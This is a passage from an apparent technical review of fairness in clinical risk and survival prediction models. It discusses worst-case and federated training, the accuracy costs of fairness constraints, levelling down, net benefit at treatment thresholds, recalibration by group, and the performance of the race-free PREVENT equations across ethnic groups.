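A difference in inputs is the most likely cause of the gap between the two teams' results. Hu and Chen reduced the number of characteristics from 19 to 14 when they prepared the data. If Keya and colleagues kept a strong predictor that Hu and Chen dropped, such as an illness severity score, both of Keya and colleagues' models would rank patients better. Training the models on each team's inputs would test this explanation. Rahman and Purushotham's later results, 0.60 for Cox and 0.61 for DeepSurv, match Hu and Chen's.

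This difference also affects the fairness results, because a characteristic that greatly improves the ranking could improve it more for one group than another. The gaps Hu and Chen found on SUPPORT may therefore not apply to a model with a C-index of 0.74.

### Hospitals that cannot pool their records

A single hospital may have too few patients from a small group for worst-case training to protect them. Several hospitals together might have enough, but privacy rules often prevent them from sharing records. In federated training, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the model's parameters to a central server. The server averages the parameters and sends the result back for another round.

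The Cox loss makes this difficult, because a patient's loss depends on patients at other hospitals. Rahman and Purushotham avoid the problem by calculating a pseudo-value for each patient before training starts:

pseudo-value at time t = n × S(t) − (n − 1) × S₋(t)

S(t) is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival for all n patients, and S₋(t) is the same estimate without the patient whose pseudo-value is being calculated. If nobody is censored, the pseudo-value is exactly 1 for a patient who is alive at time t and 0 for one who has died. For a censored patient, it estimates the unknown outcome. The network predicts these values with a loss close to squared error. Each patient's loss then depends only on her own characteristics and pseudo-values, so worst-case training works without sample splitting.

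The pseudo-values come from one survival curve for all patients, so they can be wrong if sicker patients or members of one group leave the study early more often. Rahman and Purushotham mention a version that accounts for patients' characteristics but do not test it.

Before testing the federated system, they compared the new network with other models on pooled data. The table shows the C-indices.

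| Dataset | Cox | Cox, worst-case | DeepSurv | DeepSurv, worst-case | Pseudo-value network, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| FLChain | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| SEER | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

In Rahman and Purushotham's experiments, worst-case training reduced DeepSurv's accuracy much more than the linear model's on all three datasets. DeepSurv also had larger differences in predicted survival, averaged across individual, group and intersectional measures. On SEER, this average was 0.040 for DeepSurv and 0.012 for the linear model. Hu and Chen had found a much smaller loss of accuracy for DeepSurv, especially on FLChain by age. Rahman and Purushotham were promoting a competing method and may have tuned DeepSurv less carefully, but their results suggest that worst-case training is less reliable for a neural network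 than for a linear model.

The pseudo-value network ranked patients almost as well as the ordinary models and had an average disparity of 0.003 or less. But it had poor Brier scores of 0.25 on SUPPORT, 0.24 on FLChain and 0.22 on SEER, compared with 0.21, 0.07 and 0.10 for the Cox model. These scores are little or no better than those of a constant 50% prediction, so the network probably achieved its low disparity by giving all patients similar probabilities. Such similar probabilities would also make it unsuitable for any decision based on a risk threshold. Rahman and Purushotham leave better calibration to future work.

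The federated tests split each dataset among five simulated hospitals whose patients had different typical survival times. The shared model's C-index was 0.61 on SUPPORT, 0.79 on FLChain and 0.70 on SEER, close to a federated Cox model's 0.60, 0.79 and 0.71. The shared model's Brier scores were again between 0.23 and 0.25.

The server normally weights each hospital's copy of the model by the hospital's number of patients. Rahman and Purushotham multiply this weight by the copy's C-index on held-out patients, to make accuracy more even across hospitals. If two hospitals of the same size have C-indices of 0.60 and 0.80, the first gets 43% of the weight instead of 50%. This seems to work against the aim of worst-case training, because it gives the hospital with the worst predictions less influence on the shared model.

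It did narrow the gap in a test with three simulated hospitals and data on cancer patients. The lowest hospital C-index rose from 0.67 to 0.69, but the highest fell from 0.75 to 0.73, and the third stayed at 0.73.

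## What fairness constraints cost in general

A fairness constraint limits the developer to models whose group gap is small enough. The developer could have chosen any of these models without the constraint, so the constraint either worsens the best possible fit to the training data or leaves it unchanged. It can still improve predictions for new patients. If the records are wrong, it can also bring predictions closer to what really happens to patients.

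### When a constraint improves accuracy

A fairness constraint can reduce overfitting, as a penalty on large weights does, by ruling out some of the models that fit noise. It can also correct for biased records, as *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves for a simple case.

Suppose half of the people in each of two groups, A and B, have a marker for a disease. Two-thirds of those with the marker are ill, compared with one-third of the others, so the best rule flags everyone with the marker. The records for group A are complete, but those for group B are missing two-thirds of the ill people at random. Of every nine people in group B with the marker, six are ill and three are well, but the records include only two of the ill people and all three well people. Most people with the marker in these records are therefore well, so a program that minimizes errors on them will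 flag nobody in group B.

A constraint called equal opportunity prevents this by requiring the model to flag the same share of ill people in both groups. To flag nobody in group B, the program would also have to flag nobody in group A. For every 18 people originally in each group, this would add three errors in group A and remove only one in group B. Flagging everyone with the marker meets the constraint even on the faulty records, because losing ill people at random does not change the share of ill people who have the marker, so the program finds the best rule again.

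The proof assumes that data are unlimited, that disease rates are equal in both groups and that ill people are missing from the records at random. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, but only when the most accurate model satisfies the constraint. If doctors mainly miss heart attacks with unusual symptoms, these cases are not missing at random, and the constraint may not correct for them.

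Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, used the COMPAS reoffending data to test how biased records affect measured accuracy. They treated the recorded outcomes as true, added errors that depended on group membership, and trained several classifiers on the altered data. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when judged against the altered outcomes but more accurate when judged against the original ones. A developer who has only biased records would therefore wrongly conclude that fairness reduced accuracy.

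For this test, Wick and colleagues had removed the real differences in reoffending between the groups. When they left those differences in, the constraint lowered accuracy at first and helped only after they had added enough errors. They also left some people out of the training data, so that fewer members of the protected group had positive outcomes there than in the test data. Two fairness methods then overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and got a different result for one of the two methods, which gives some training examples extra weight. This method corrected for missing people but not for wrong outcomes.

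### When groups have different risks

Now suppose the records are correct, and two groups of equal size have true average five-year risks of 20% and 10%. A constraint requires the same average prediction for both. The shared value that loses the least accuracy is 15%, which understates the first group's average risk by five percentage points and overstates the second's by five. If nine-tenths of patients belong to the higher-risk group, that value is 19%, almost twice the smaller group's true average risk.

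The Brier score hardly changes. If a model gives everyone in a group the same risk, moving the predictions for the two equal groups to 15% raises the score from 0.125 to 0.1275. The increase is the square of the error, 0.05², so closing half the gap raises the score only a quarter as much as closing all of it. A mild penalty can therefore seem harmless even when a strong one does serious damage.

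A hospital might instead require that the model be calibrated in each group, that patients who die have the same average predicted risk in both groups, and that the same hold for patients who survive. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same event rate. A score can come close to meeting all three only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have almost the same event rate.

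A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated model, a group's average prediction equals its event rate, p. If y is the average prediction for patients who have the event and x is the average for those who do not, then

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The calculation fails only for a perfect model, where x is 0 and y is 1.

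In the example with risks of 20% and 10%, suppose that patients who die have an average predicted risk of 40% in both groups. Survivors must then average 15% in the higher-risk group and 6.7% in the other. If the model had enough information to predict an average risk of 90% for the patients who die, survivors would average 2.5% and 1.1%, a much smaller difference.

The theorem applies to any risk score, so switching from a Cox model to a neural one does not avoid the conflict. Better information about patients makes the conflict milder, but fitting the same information more closely may not. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) proves that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups, and that as a score approaches the best possible one, its predictions differ more between groups, even among people with the same outcome.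 A neural model could therefore show a wider gap than a Cox model on these measures because it is more accurate.

### Penalties on clinical prediction models

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) measured how much performance models lose under fairness constraints. They used records from 198,644 Stanford hospital patients, 8.1 million people in a US insurance database and 26,170 intensive-care patients. Neural networks predicted yes-or-no outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of at least a week, or readmission within 30 days. The study covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute (race, sex or age).

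For each combination, they tried six penalties at ten strengths. The simplest adds up, over all groups,

(average prediction in the group − average prediction overall)²

using the logarithm of predicted risk. Another version includes only patients who had the event, and a third compares patients with and without the event separately. The other three penalties make the same comparisons between whole distributions of predictions instead of averages.

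Without a penalty, the models were already close to calibrated in each group. For readmission at Stanford, average predictions were within one percentage point of the observed risk in every racial group. Ranking accuracy varied much more between groups, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients.

The penalties that took outcomes into account made predictions worse for nearly every group, and stronger penalties generally did more harm. One of them, applied to readmission by age, reduced the difference in predictions between age groups from 0.041 to 0.001 but greatly reduced ranking accuracy at every age. Giving every patient the same prediction would satisfy all six penalties, so a strong enough penalty pushes the model towards identical predictions.

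Penalties that did not use outcomes had more varied effects. Some hardly changed accuracy, and one raised the area under the curve for Black patients in the readmission model from 0.66 to 0.69. A penalty can therefore help a poorly served group, but this improvement was an exception among the 25 combinations.

Pfohl and colleagues caution that penalties may reduce performance more than methods that limit the gap directly. Those methods adjust the strength of the penalty during training to keep the gap within the limit, so they need not shrink it any further. However, they are usually guaranteed to succeed only if the training problem is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a solution that is only better than nearby ones. Fitting a linear Cox model is a convex problem, but training a neural network is not. The study included no linear models, so we cannot tell from it whether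 penalties reduce performance more in flexible models.

### Why four public programmes lost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. Their models selected people, buildings or projects to receive limited resources. One selected 500 people in Johnson County, Kansas, for mental health outreach because they were likely to return to jail. Others selected 10,000 students in El Salvador at risk of dropping out, apartment buildings in San Jose for safety inspections, and 1,000 classroom projects at risk of going unfunded.

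Rodolfa and colleagues measured recall, the share of those in need whom a programme would reach. In Kansas, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among the Salvadoran students was much larger. The researchers then set a different cut-off for each group, which equalised recall without changing the total number selected. They chose the cut-offs on earlier data and tested them on later data. The share of selected cases that were in need changed by less than one percentage point in all four projects.

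This reduced performance less than the penalties did because it left every score unchanged and affected only people near the cut-offs. Suppose a programme with 500 places replaces 20 people who each have a 50% risk with 20 people from another group who each have a 45% risk. On average, it reaches one fewer person in need, which lowers its success rate by only 0.2 percentage points. But it reaches nine more people in need from the second group and ten fewer from the first, which may be enough to equalise recall. Pfohl and colleagues, by contrast, retrained their models and measured the ranking of all patients.

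Rodolfa and colleagues expect fairness constraints to reduce accuracy more in programmes that select a larger share of people, because the cut-offs would have to move further. They also expect a larger reduction if the recorded characteristics predict need much less well in one group. Their results are therefore most relevant to a hospital with a few places to fill, and provide little evidence about how much accuracy would be lost by equalising the risks that doctors discuss with each patient.

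### Survival prediction from medical images

In *The Boundaries of Fair AI in Medical Image Prognosis*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 20,000 survival models to predict death in hospital from chest X-rays, Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and late macular degeneration, a cause of sight loss, from photographs of the eye. They added five fairness methods to DeepHit, including worst-case training, rebalancing the groups, and learning image features that do not reveal a patient's group. For each method, they chose the model that was fairest on validation data, within the same 5% limit on lost accuracy that Keya and colleagues used.

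The table shows the results of worst-case training, calculated from the percentage changes that Pham and colleagues report.

| Images and groups | C-index | Gap in C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, age | 0.742 → 0.695 | 0.077 → 0.063 |
| Brain, sex | 0.738 → 0.726 | 0.158 → 0.040 |
| Eye, age | 0.813 → 0.814 | 0.022 → 0.021 |
| Eye, race | 0.845 → 0.833 | 0.111 → 0.070 |
| Eye, sex | 0.818 → 0.813 | 0.013 → 0.001 |
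| Chest, age | 0.762 → 0.750 | 0.059 → 0.049 |
| Chest, race | 0.762 → 0.756 | 0.040 → 0.038 |
| Chest, sex | 0.762 → 0.753 | 0.021 → 0.019 |

Worst-case training narrowed the C-index gap between groups in all eight comparisons but lowered the C-index in seven. The gap in the area under the ROC curve widened in five comparisons, and the gap in the Brier score widened in all three involving chest X-rays. In the comparison of age groups on brain scans, the C-index fell by more than the 5% limit, because that limit applied only to the validation patients.

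Each of the other four methods widened the C-index gap in two of the eight comparisons. On chest X-rays, no method changed the racial gap by more than 5% of its original size. The methods tended to help most where the groups' data differed most, and sometimes widened gaps where the differences were small. Overall, no method reduced gaps significantly better than plain DeepHit, although a test based on so few datasets could miss a modest benefit.

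### Constraints that hold only in training

A large network can satisfy a constraint on its training data without treating new patients more equally. If it fits every training patient perfectly, the error is zero in every group, so a penalty has no gap to reduce. A linear Cox model with ten weights cannot fit every patient, so differences in error between groups remain visible during training. DeepSurv falls between these two cases, depending on its size and when training stops.

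*Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays to demonstrate the problem. The table shows the gap between women and men in the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the conditions.

| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
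| Difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Difference in error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Difference in positive predictions | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that a penalty can make a network less fair on new images. However, the test set had only 234 images, so chance could account for much of the difference between its gaps with and without a penalty. The validation set had about 44,700 images, and its gaps were small either way. It is safer to conclude that the penalties made little difference. Even when they were applied to the validation images during training, the gaps on those images grew slightly.

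The penalty on differences in loss had the best test result by sex. For consolidation, a lung abnormality, it cut the gap between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016 but widened the differences between age groups. Worst-case training had a similar side effect on the linear Cox model for SEER.

Validation data can also give misleading results if they resemble the training data too closely. In a face-recognition test, Cherepanova and colleagues adjusted training to separate women's faces more clearly. The accuracy gap between the sexes fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of other people. A hospital with several records per patient should therefore avoid dividing one patient's records between the training and validation sets.

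Other studies have found the same weakness. In one experiment by Pfohl and colleagues, a penalty intended to equalise predictions for women and men who were later readmitted increased the difference on test patients from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Rodolfa and colleagues chose the best model separately for each ethnic group. This was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Kansas data, probably because the model that looked best on so few people often did so by chance. When they resampled the data to raise the Hispanic share above 20%, the method worked about as well as using one model for everyone.

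### The levelling-down objection

A fairness constraint may hold for new patients and still help nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical program that predicts lung cancer but misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it flags 60 of every 100 Black patients who will develop cancer, and 80 of every 100 white patients who will. The developer first flags more Black patients with borderline scores, which raises their figure to 70 but also causes more false alarms. The developer then flags fewer white patients until their figure also reaches 70. This second step makes the program miss ten more cancers among every 100 white patients who will develop the disease, without benefiting any Black patients.

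Developers can do this without intending to. A requirement for equal recall does not specify how high recall should be, so the program ends up at the level that preserves the most accuracy. Reclassifying borderline patients in both groups reduces accuracy the least. Raising recall for Black patients to 80 would mean flagging people whom the program rates as very likely to be healthy, which would reduce accuracy more than bringing both groups to a recall in between.

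When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the worse-served group gained and the better-served group lost. They also report that *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that most fairness methods for image recognition equalised recall by lowering average recall in every group.

Philosophers have long debated whether levelling down can be good in any way. Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake, so they can consider the equal result better in one respect even if nobody gains. Critics give the example of a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If only equality mattered, it would be better for all three to drown. Most egalitarians avoid this conclusion because they also value welfare, but they would then need to explain why a smaller gap is worth ten missed cancers.

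A more practical defence of levelling down is that it can put pressure on people in power. Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support for their cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise make a model worse for the better-served group, so that a company cannot profit from it until it works for everyone. This argument supports delaying a model's release, but it is a poor reason to use the worse version on patients.

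Sometimes one group has to lose because resources are limited. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes this kind of loss from avoidable levelling down. The Kansas programme had 500 places, so selecting more people from one group meant selecting fewer from another. In the lung cancer example, missing more cancers in white patients frees no resources for Black patients unless the hospital is short of follow-up scans.

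Like Matos and colleagues, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum for every group. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets developers set these minimums, for example a recall of at least 0.7 in every group on a set of skin images. A model could meet a minimum for recall alone by flagging everybody, so the hospital would also need to limit false alarms. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that equalising the share of each group that reaches a minimum can still lead to levelling down, because the share could fall in every group.

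Tan and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which no group's error may be higher than it was without the fairness method. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a similar baseline for each group. Sometimes no model can satisfy both, for example when doctors record risk factors less completely for women than for men. A hospital would then have to accept the gap until it collected better data on women.

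Minimizing the highest error among named groups offers weaker protection. *M²FGB* (2025) notes that, in convex problems, this approach never harms a better-served group unless the worst-served group gains. However, a tiny gain may come with a large harm. The guarantee can apply to a linear Cox model but generally not to a neural one, and it does not extend to new patients. To check for harm, a hospital has to compare the constrained and unconstrained models on the same held-out patients in each group. If a group has only a few dozen events, this comparison could miss even a substantial loss of accuracy.

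## Turning predicted risks into treatment decisions

A risk model helps or harms patients only through the decisions that doctors base on it. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a ten-year risk above 10%. If a neural model correctly swaps the ranking of two patients whose risks are 2% and 4%, the C-index rises, but neither patient gets different care. The C-index gain of 0.01 to 0.03 that neural models usually achieve could come mostly from pairs like this, or from changes that move many people across the threshold. To find out, a hospital has to count how many patients in each group doctors would treat correctly using each model.

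### Net benefit

Net benefit turns that count into a single number:

net benefit = (cases treated − non-cases treated × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

Cases are patients who would have the event without treatment, and t is the risk threshold. A doctor who chooses a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each case treated. At that threshold, t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so the formula gives each unnecessary treatment one ninth the weight of a treated case. Treating nobody scores 0.

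Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, half the people have a 5% risk and half a 15% risk. In group B, 80% of people have a 5% risk and 20% a 15% risk. Doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 500 | 200 |
| Cases treated | 75 of 100 (75%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |
| Non-cases treated | 425 of 900 (47%) | 170 of 930 (18%) |
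| Net benefit per 1,000 people | 27.8 | 11.1 |

Everyone with a 15% risk gets treatment and nobody with a 5% risk does, whichever group they belong to. The error rates differ because group B has fewer high-risk people. Someone comparing only those rates might wrongly conclude that the model neglects group B, because doctors miss more than half of its cases.

To treat the same share of cases in both groups and the same share of non-cases, without treating everyone or no one, the hospital would have to treat people with the same risk differently. The least harmful way is to leave 142 of the 500 high-risk people in group A untreated and treat 152 of the 800 low-risk people in group B. Doctors would then treat 54% of cases and 34% of non-cases in both groups, but net benefit would fall from 27.8 to 19.9 in group A and from 11.1 to 2.7 in group B. A training constraint can have the same effect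 by distorting the predicted risks, even if the official threshold stays at 10%.

Poor calibration can also eliminate the benefit. According to *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment*, the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated ten-year risk for Black men by 125% in Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large health system. In group A, an error of that size would raise predicted risks of 5% and 15% to 11% and 34%. Doctors would then treat everyone, and net benefit would fall from 27.8 to 0, although the C-index would not change.

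Ordinary net benefit is less suitable for comparing the health of two groups. Treating nobody scores 0 in both, even though group A has 100 cases and group B has 70. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a version that includes this difference:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − event rate + λ × net benefit

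where λ is the share of events that treatment prevents. If treatment prevents a quarter of them, group A rises from 0.900 to 0.907 and group B from 0.930 to 0.933. The model therefore narrows the health gap between the groups, despite their unequal error rates.

### Fairness criteria and cholesterol guidelines

Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) studied this conflict in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, using data on 25,619 people from six American cohorts. US guidelines at the time recommended that doctors consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk above 7.5%, and more intensive treatment above 20%. The researchers trained a logistic regression, weighted to account for censoring, and then recalibrated it separately for Black women, White and other women, Black men, and White and other men. They also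 trained a version that penalized differences in error rates between these groups at the two thresholds.

The penalty hardly affected ranking, lowering the area under the ROC curve from 0.827 to 0.822. But the reported calibration errors imply that, under the penalised model, people with a predicted risk of 7.5% had an actual risk of about 4%, and those with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 44%. A doctor following the guidelines would have treated some people too early and others far too late.

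After recalibration, the actual risk at the 7.5% threshold was within about 0.1 percentage points of the predicted risk, but error rates differed more between groups. Recalibration was less reliable at a predicted risk of 20%, where Black men's actual risk was about 17% before recalibration and 27% afterwards. Few people had risks that high, and only 2,562 people of all races were available for recalibration, so chance may explain much of this change.

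Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested more methods on a large US insurance database. They compared ordinary training on everyone with separate models for each group, penalties on differences in accuracy between groups, and training to improve results for whichever named group was worst served. The groups included people with diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis, as well as groups defined by race and sex. To calculate net benefit, the researchers assumed that statins prevent 27.5% of cardiovascular events.

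Some methods slightly raised net benefit for some groups, but only because they improved calibration near the threshold. With thresholds adjusted for calibration errors, no method gave any group a higher net benefit than ordinary training on all patients. A strong penalty on differences in error rates pushed predictions towards the average risk and reduced net benefit in every racial group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of this loss but also brought back the differences in error rates.

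These results depend on Pfohl and colleagues' assumptions that the records are equally accurate for every group, that treatment has the same value at a given risk in every group, and that there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. Limited places create a trade-off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied lung cancer screening in the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people, with scans capped at 3% of people. They varied the thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. Among the best options, subgroup net benefit for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000 people, while overall net benefit varied by 0.8. A hospital could therefore help the most deprived people considerably more with little loss of overall net benefit, without retraining the model.

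A developer could also train a model directly for the decision. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) proposes training on a smooth approximation of net benefit, because net benefit itself, like the number of ranking errors, changes too abruptly to guide training. A model trained for a particular threshold may need retraining when guidelines change.

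### Recalibrating each group

Recalibration corrects predicted risks after training. The analyst compares predictions with outcomes in one group and fits a curve that converts the predictions into more accurate ones. For a Cox model or DeepSurv, the analyst can keep the log-risks and estimate a new baseline hazard for each group. If the predictions are too extreme or too similar, the analyst can also multiply the log-risks by a constant. Neither change affects the ranking of patients within a group.

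*Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* reports that recalibrating the Pooled Cohort Equations by sex and race brought their average predictions closer to the observed risks in every group except White women, but did not change the C-indices. Rescaling also removed much of the error from both the linear and neural models that Deng and colleagues tested in MESA.

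Retraining risk equations on a health system's own patients can have a large effect on treatment. *Estimation of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Among Patients in the Veterans Affairs Health Care System* compares the original equations with a version retrained on patients from that system. The original equations put 18.6% of White men and 13.6% of Black men above a statin threshold when the retrained version put them below it. The original equations also put 3.9% of White women and 5.2% of Black women in a higher risk category than the retrained version did.

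Recalibration needs far less data than training a new model because it estimates only an adjustment to existing predictions. But it cannot fix a model's poor ranking of patients within a group or correct outcomes that doctors failed to record. It also requires the hospital to know each patient's group, which again raises the question of whether a risk score should use race.

### Including race or leaving it out

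Some hospitals have removed race from their risk scores. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) describes two competing ideas of fairness. One is that patients with the same clinical characteristics should get the same care, which favours leaving race out. The other is that groups with worse outcomes should get more care, which favours including race if nothing else in the records captures the difference in outcomes. Critics also worry that using race makes the effects of racism look like biology.

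Khor and colleagues tested four Cox models on 4,230 patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer. The first left out race and ethnicity. The second included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. The third let every characteristic have a different effect in each racial or ethnic group, and the fourth was a set of separate models, one for each group. The table compares the first two, assuming doctors offer intensive follow-up to anyone with a three-year recurrence risk of at least 5%. It gives net benefit as a percentage of the maximum possible.

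| Group | Recurrences missed, race omitted → included | Patients followed unnecessarily, race omitted → included | Net benefit, race omitted → included | Net benefit of following everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7 → 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5 → 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2 → 66.2 | 67.5 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7 → 67.5 | 62.3 |

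Including race in the model reduced missed recurrences in all three minority groups, but more patients in those groups had unnecessary follow-up. It also greatly improved calibration for Black patients. Without race, the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones.

Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. Net benefit gives this conclusion weaker support, because it rose for Hispanic and Asian patients but fell for Black and White patients, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for it. For Hispanic patients, following everyone was better than using any of the four models. The area under the ROC curve did not rise for any group. The gap between groups narrowed from 0.073 to 0.047, mainly because the figure for Black patients fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

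Fitting a separate model to each group made the ranking of patients less accurate in every group. For Hispanic and Asian patients, the area under the curve fell from 0.72 to 0.68. The Asian and Pacific Islander group had only about 60 recurrences within three years, too few to estimate a full set of weights reliably. Separate neural networks would probably have overfitted even more.

The UK Biobank gives clearer evidence for including ethnicity. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues predicted the five-year risk of diabetes in 477,558 people and assumed that everyone with a risk above 15% would enter a prevention programme. In Asian people, a logistic regression that included ethnicity raised subgroup net benefit by 55 per 10,000 people compared with treating nobody. Leaving ethnicity out reduced that gain by 32 per 10,000 because the model underestimated Asian people's risk. Including ethnicity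 also narrowed the gap in subgroup net benefit between White and Asian people from 421 to 373 per 10,000, with no loss to White people.

They also trained a separate model for each ethnic group, adding people from other groups to the training data and giving more weight to those who most resembled the group. This avoids some of the problems of small samples, and the resulting models did about as well as the single model that included ethnicity. Boosted trees performed about as well as logistic regression and also benefited from having ethnicity as an input, so their flexibility did not make up for leaving it out.

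Collecting more data from a small group would help both kinds of model, but a neural model usually needs more data. Better measurements may sometimes remove the need to include race. Khor and colleagues point to kidney-function equations that remained accurate within each group after researchers replaced race with other information.

### The race-free PREVENT equations

PREVENT, the American Heart Association's replacement for the Pooled Cohort Equations, leaves out race and adds kidney function. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the 2026 US cholesterol guideline recommends PREVENT as the first step in assessing cardiovascular risk. Two large studies have tested it in narrowly defined ethnic groups. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 patients in Northern California.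 Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, studied 542,848 adults in Southern California.

The table shows results for all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure. PREVENT overestimated risk where the calibration slope is below 1 or the ratio of predicted to observed risk is above 1.

| Group | C-index, north | Calibration slope, north | C-index, south | Predicted ÷ observed, south |
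|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.764 | 0.84 |
| Black | 0.77 | 1.16 | – | – |
| Hispanic | 0.80 | 1.02 | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.806 | 1.29 |
| Filipino | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.760 | 1.06 |
| Korean | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.748 | 1.39 |
| Asian Indian (north), South Asian (south) | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.761 | 1.08 |
| Pacific Islander | – | – | 0.757 | 0.86 |

In both studies, PREVENT ranked Chinese adults by risk more accurately than White adults, but it overestimated Chinese adults' risk and underestimated White adults' risk. A single recalibration could not correct both errors, because raising all the predictions would reduce the underestimates for White adults but worsen the overestimates for Chinese adults. The development study for PREVENT included 83,602 Asian people, so a small sample is not the obvious explanation. But they made up only 3% of the total, and equations that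 omit ethnicity cannot give them a separate baseline risk.

A longer version of PREVENT adds blood sugar, a urine test and neighbourhood deprivation. In the southern study, it moved the ratio of predicted to observed risk closer to 1 for Asian adults as a whole (from 1.18 to 0.96) but further from 1 for White adults (from 0.84 to 0.63). The C-index rose by only 0.003 in both groups. Au and colleagues suggest that Asian adults were more likely to lack the extra tests, but their table shows the reverse, with blood sugar results missing for 70% of Asian adults and 76% of White adults.

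Retraining on local data may not solve the problem either. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) re-estimated PREVENT's weights using records from 554,675 US adults and tried adding social factors such as education, but neither change helped much. Wang, Tian and colleagues judge PREVENT to be fair overall, though at the 95th percentile of predicted risk, 10.3% of White people had an event, compared with 6.6% of Asian people. If the percentiles were calculated separately for each group, some of this difference may reflect a real difference in risk.

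Calibration matters more now that the guideline uses lower thresholds. *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (White, 2026) lists the new cut-offs for ten-year risk as 3%, 5% and 10%. According to the *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (Guideline Central, 2026), they were lowered because PREVENT's estimates are about 40 to 50% lower than those of the older equations, and because the benefits of statins in trials exceeded the harms from a risk of about 3%. The cut-offs apply to the risk of heart attack and stroke, excluding heart failure. PREVENT overestimated this risk by 49% for Chinese adults in the southern study. If the error is the same at every level of risk, a predicted 10% means an actual risk of about 7% for those adults and about 12% for Black patients in the northern study.

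The choice of guideline can also affect far more people than the choice between Cox and DeepSurv. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more US adults now qualify for statins. The largest increase was among middle-aged people whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is raised.

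### What studies report for each group

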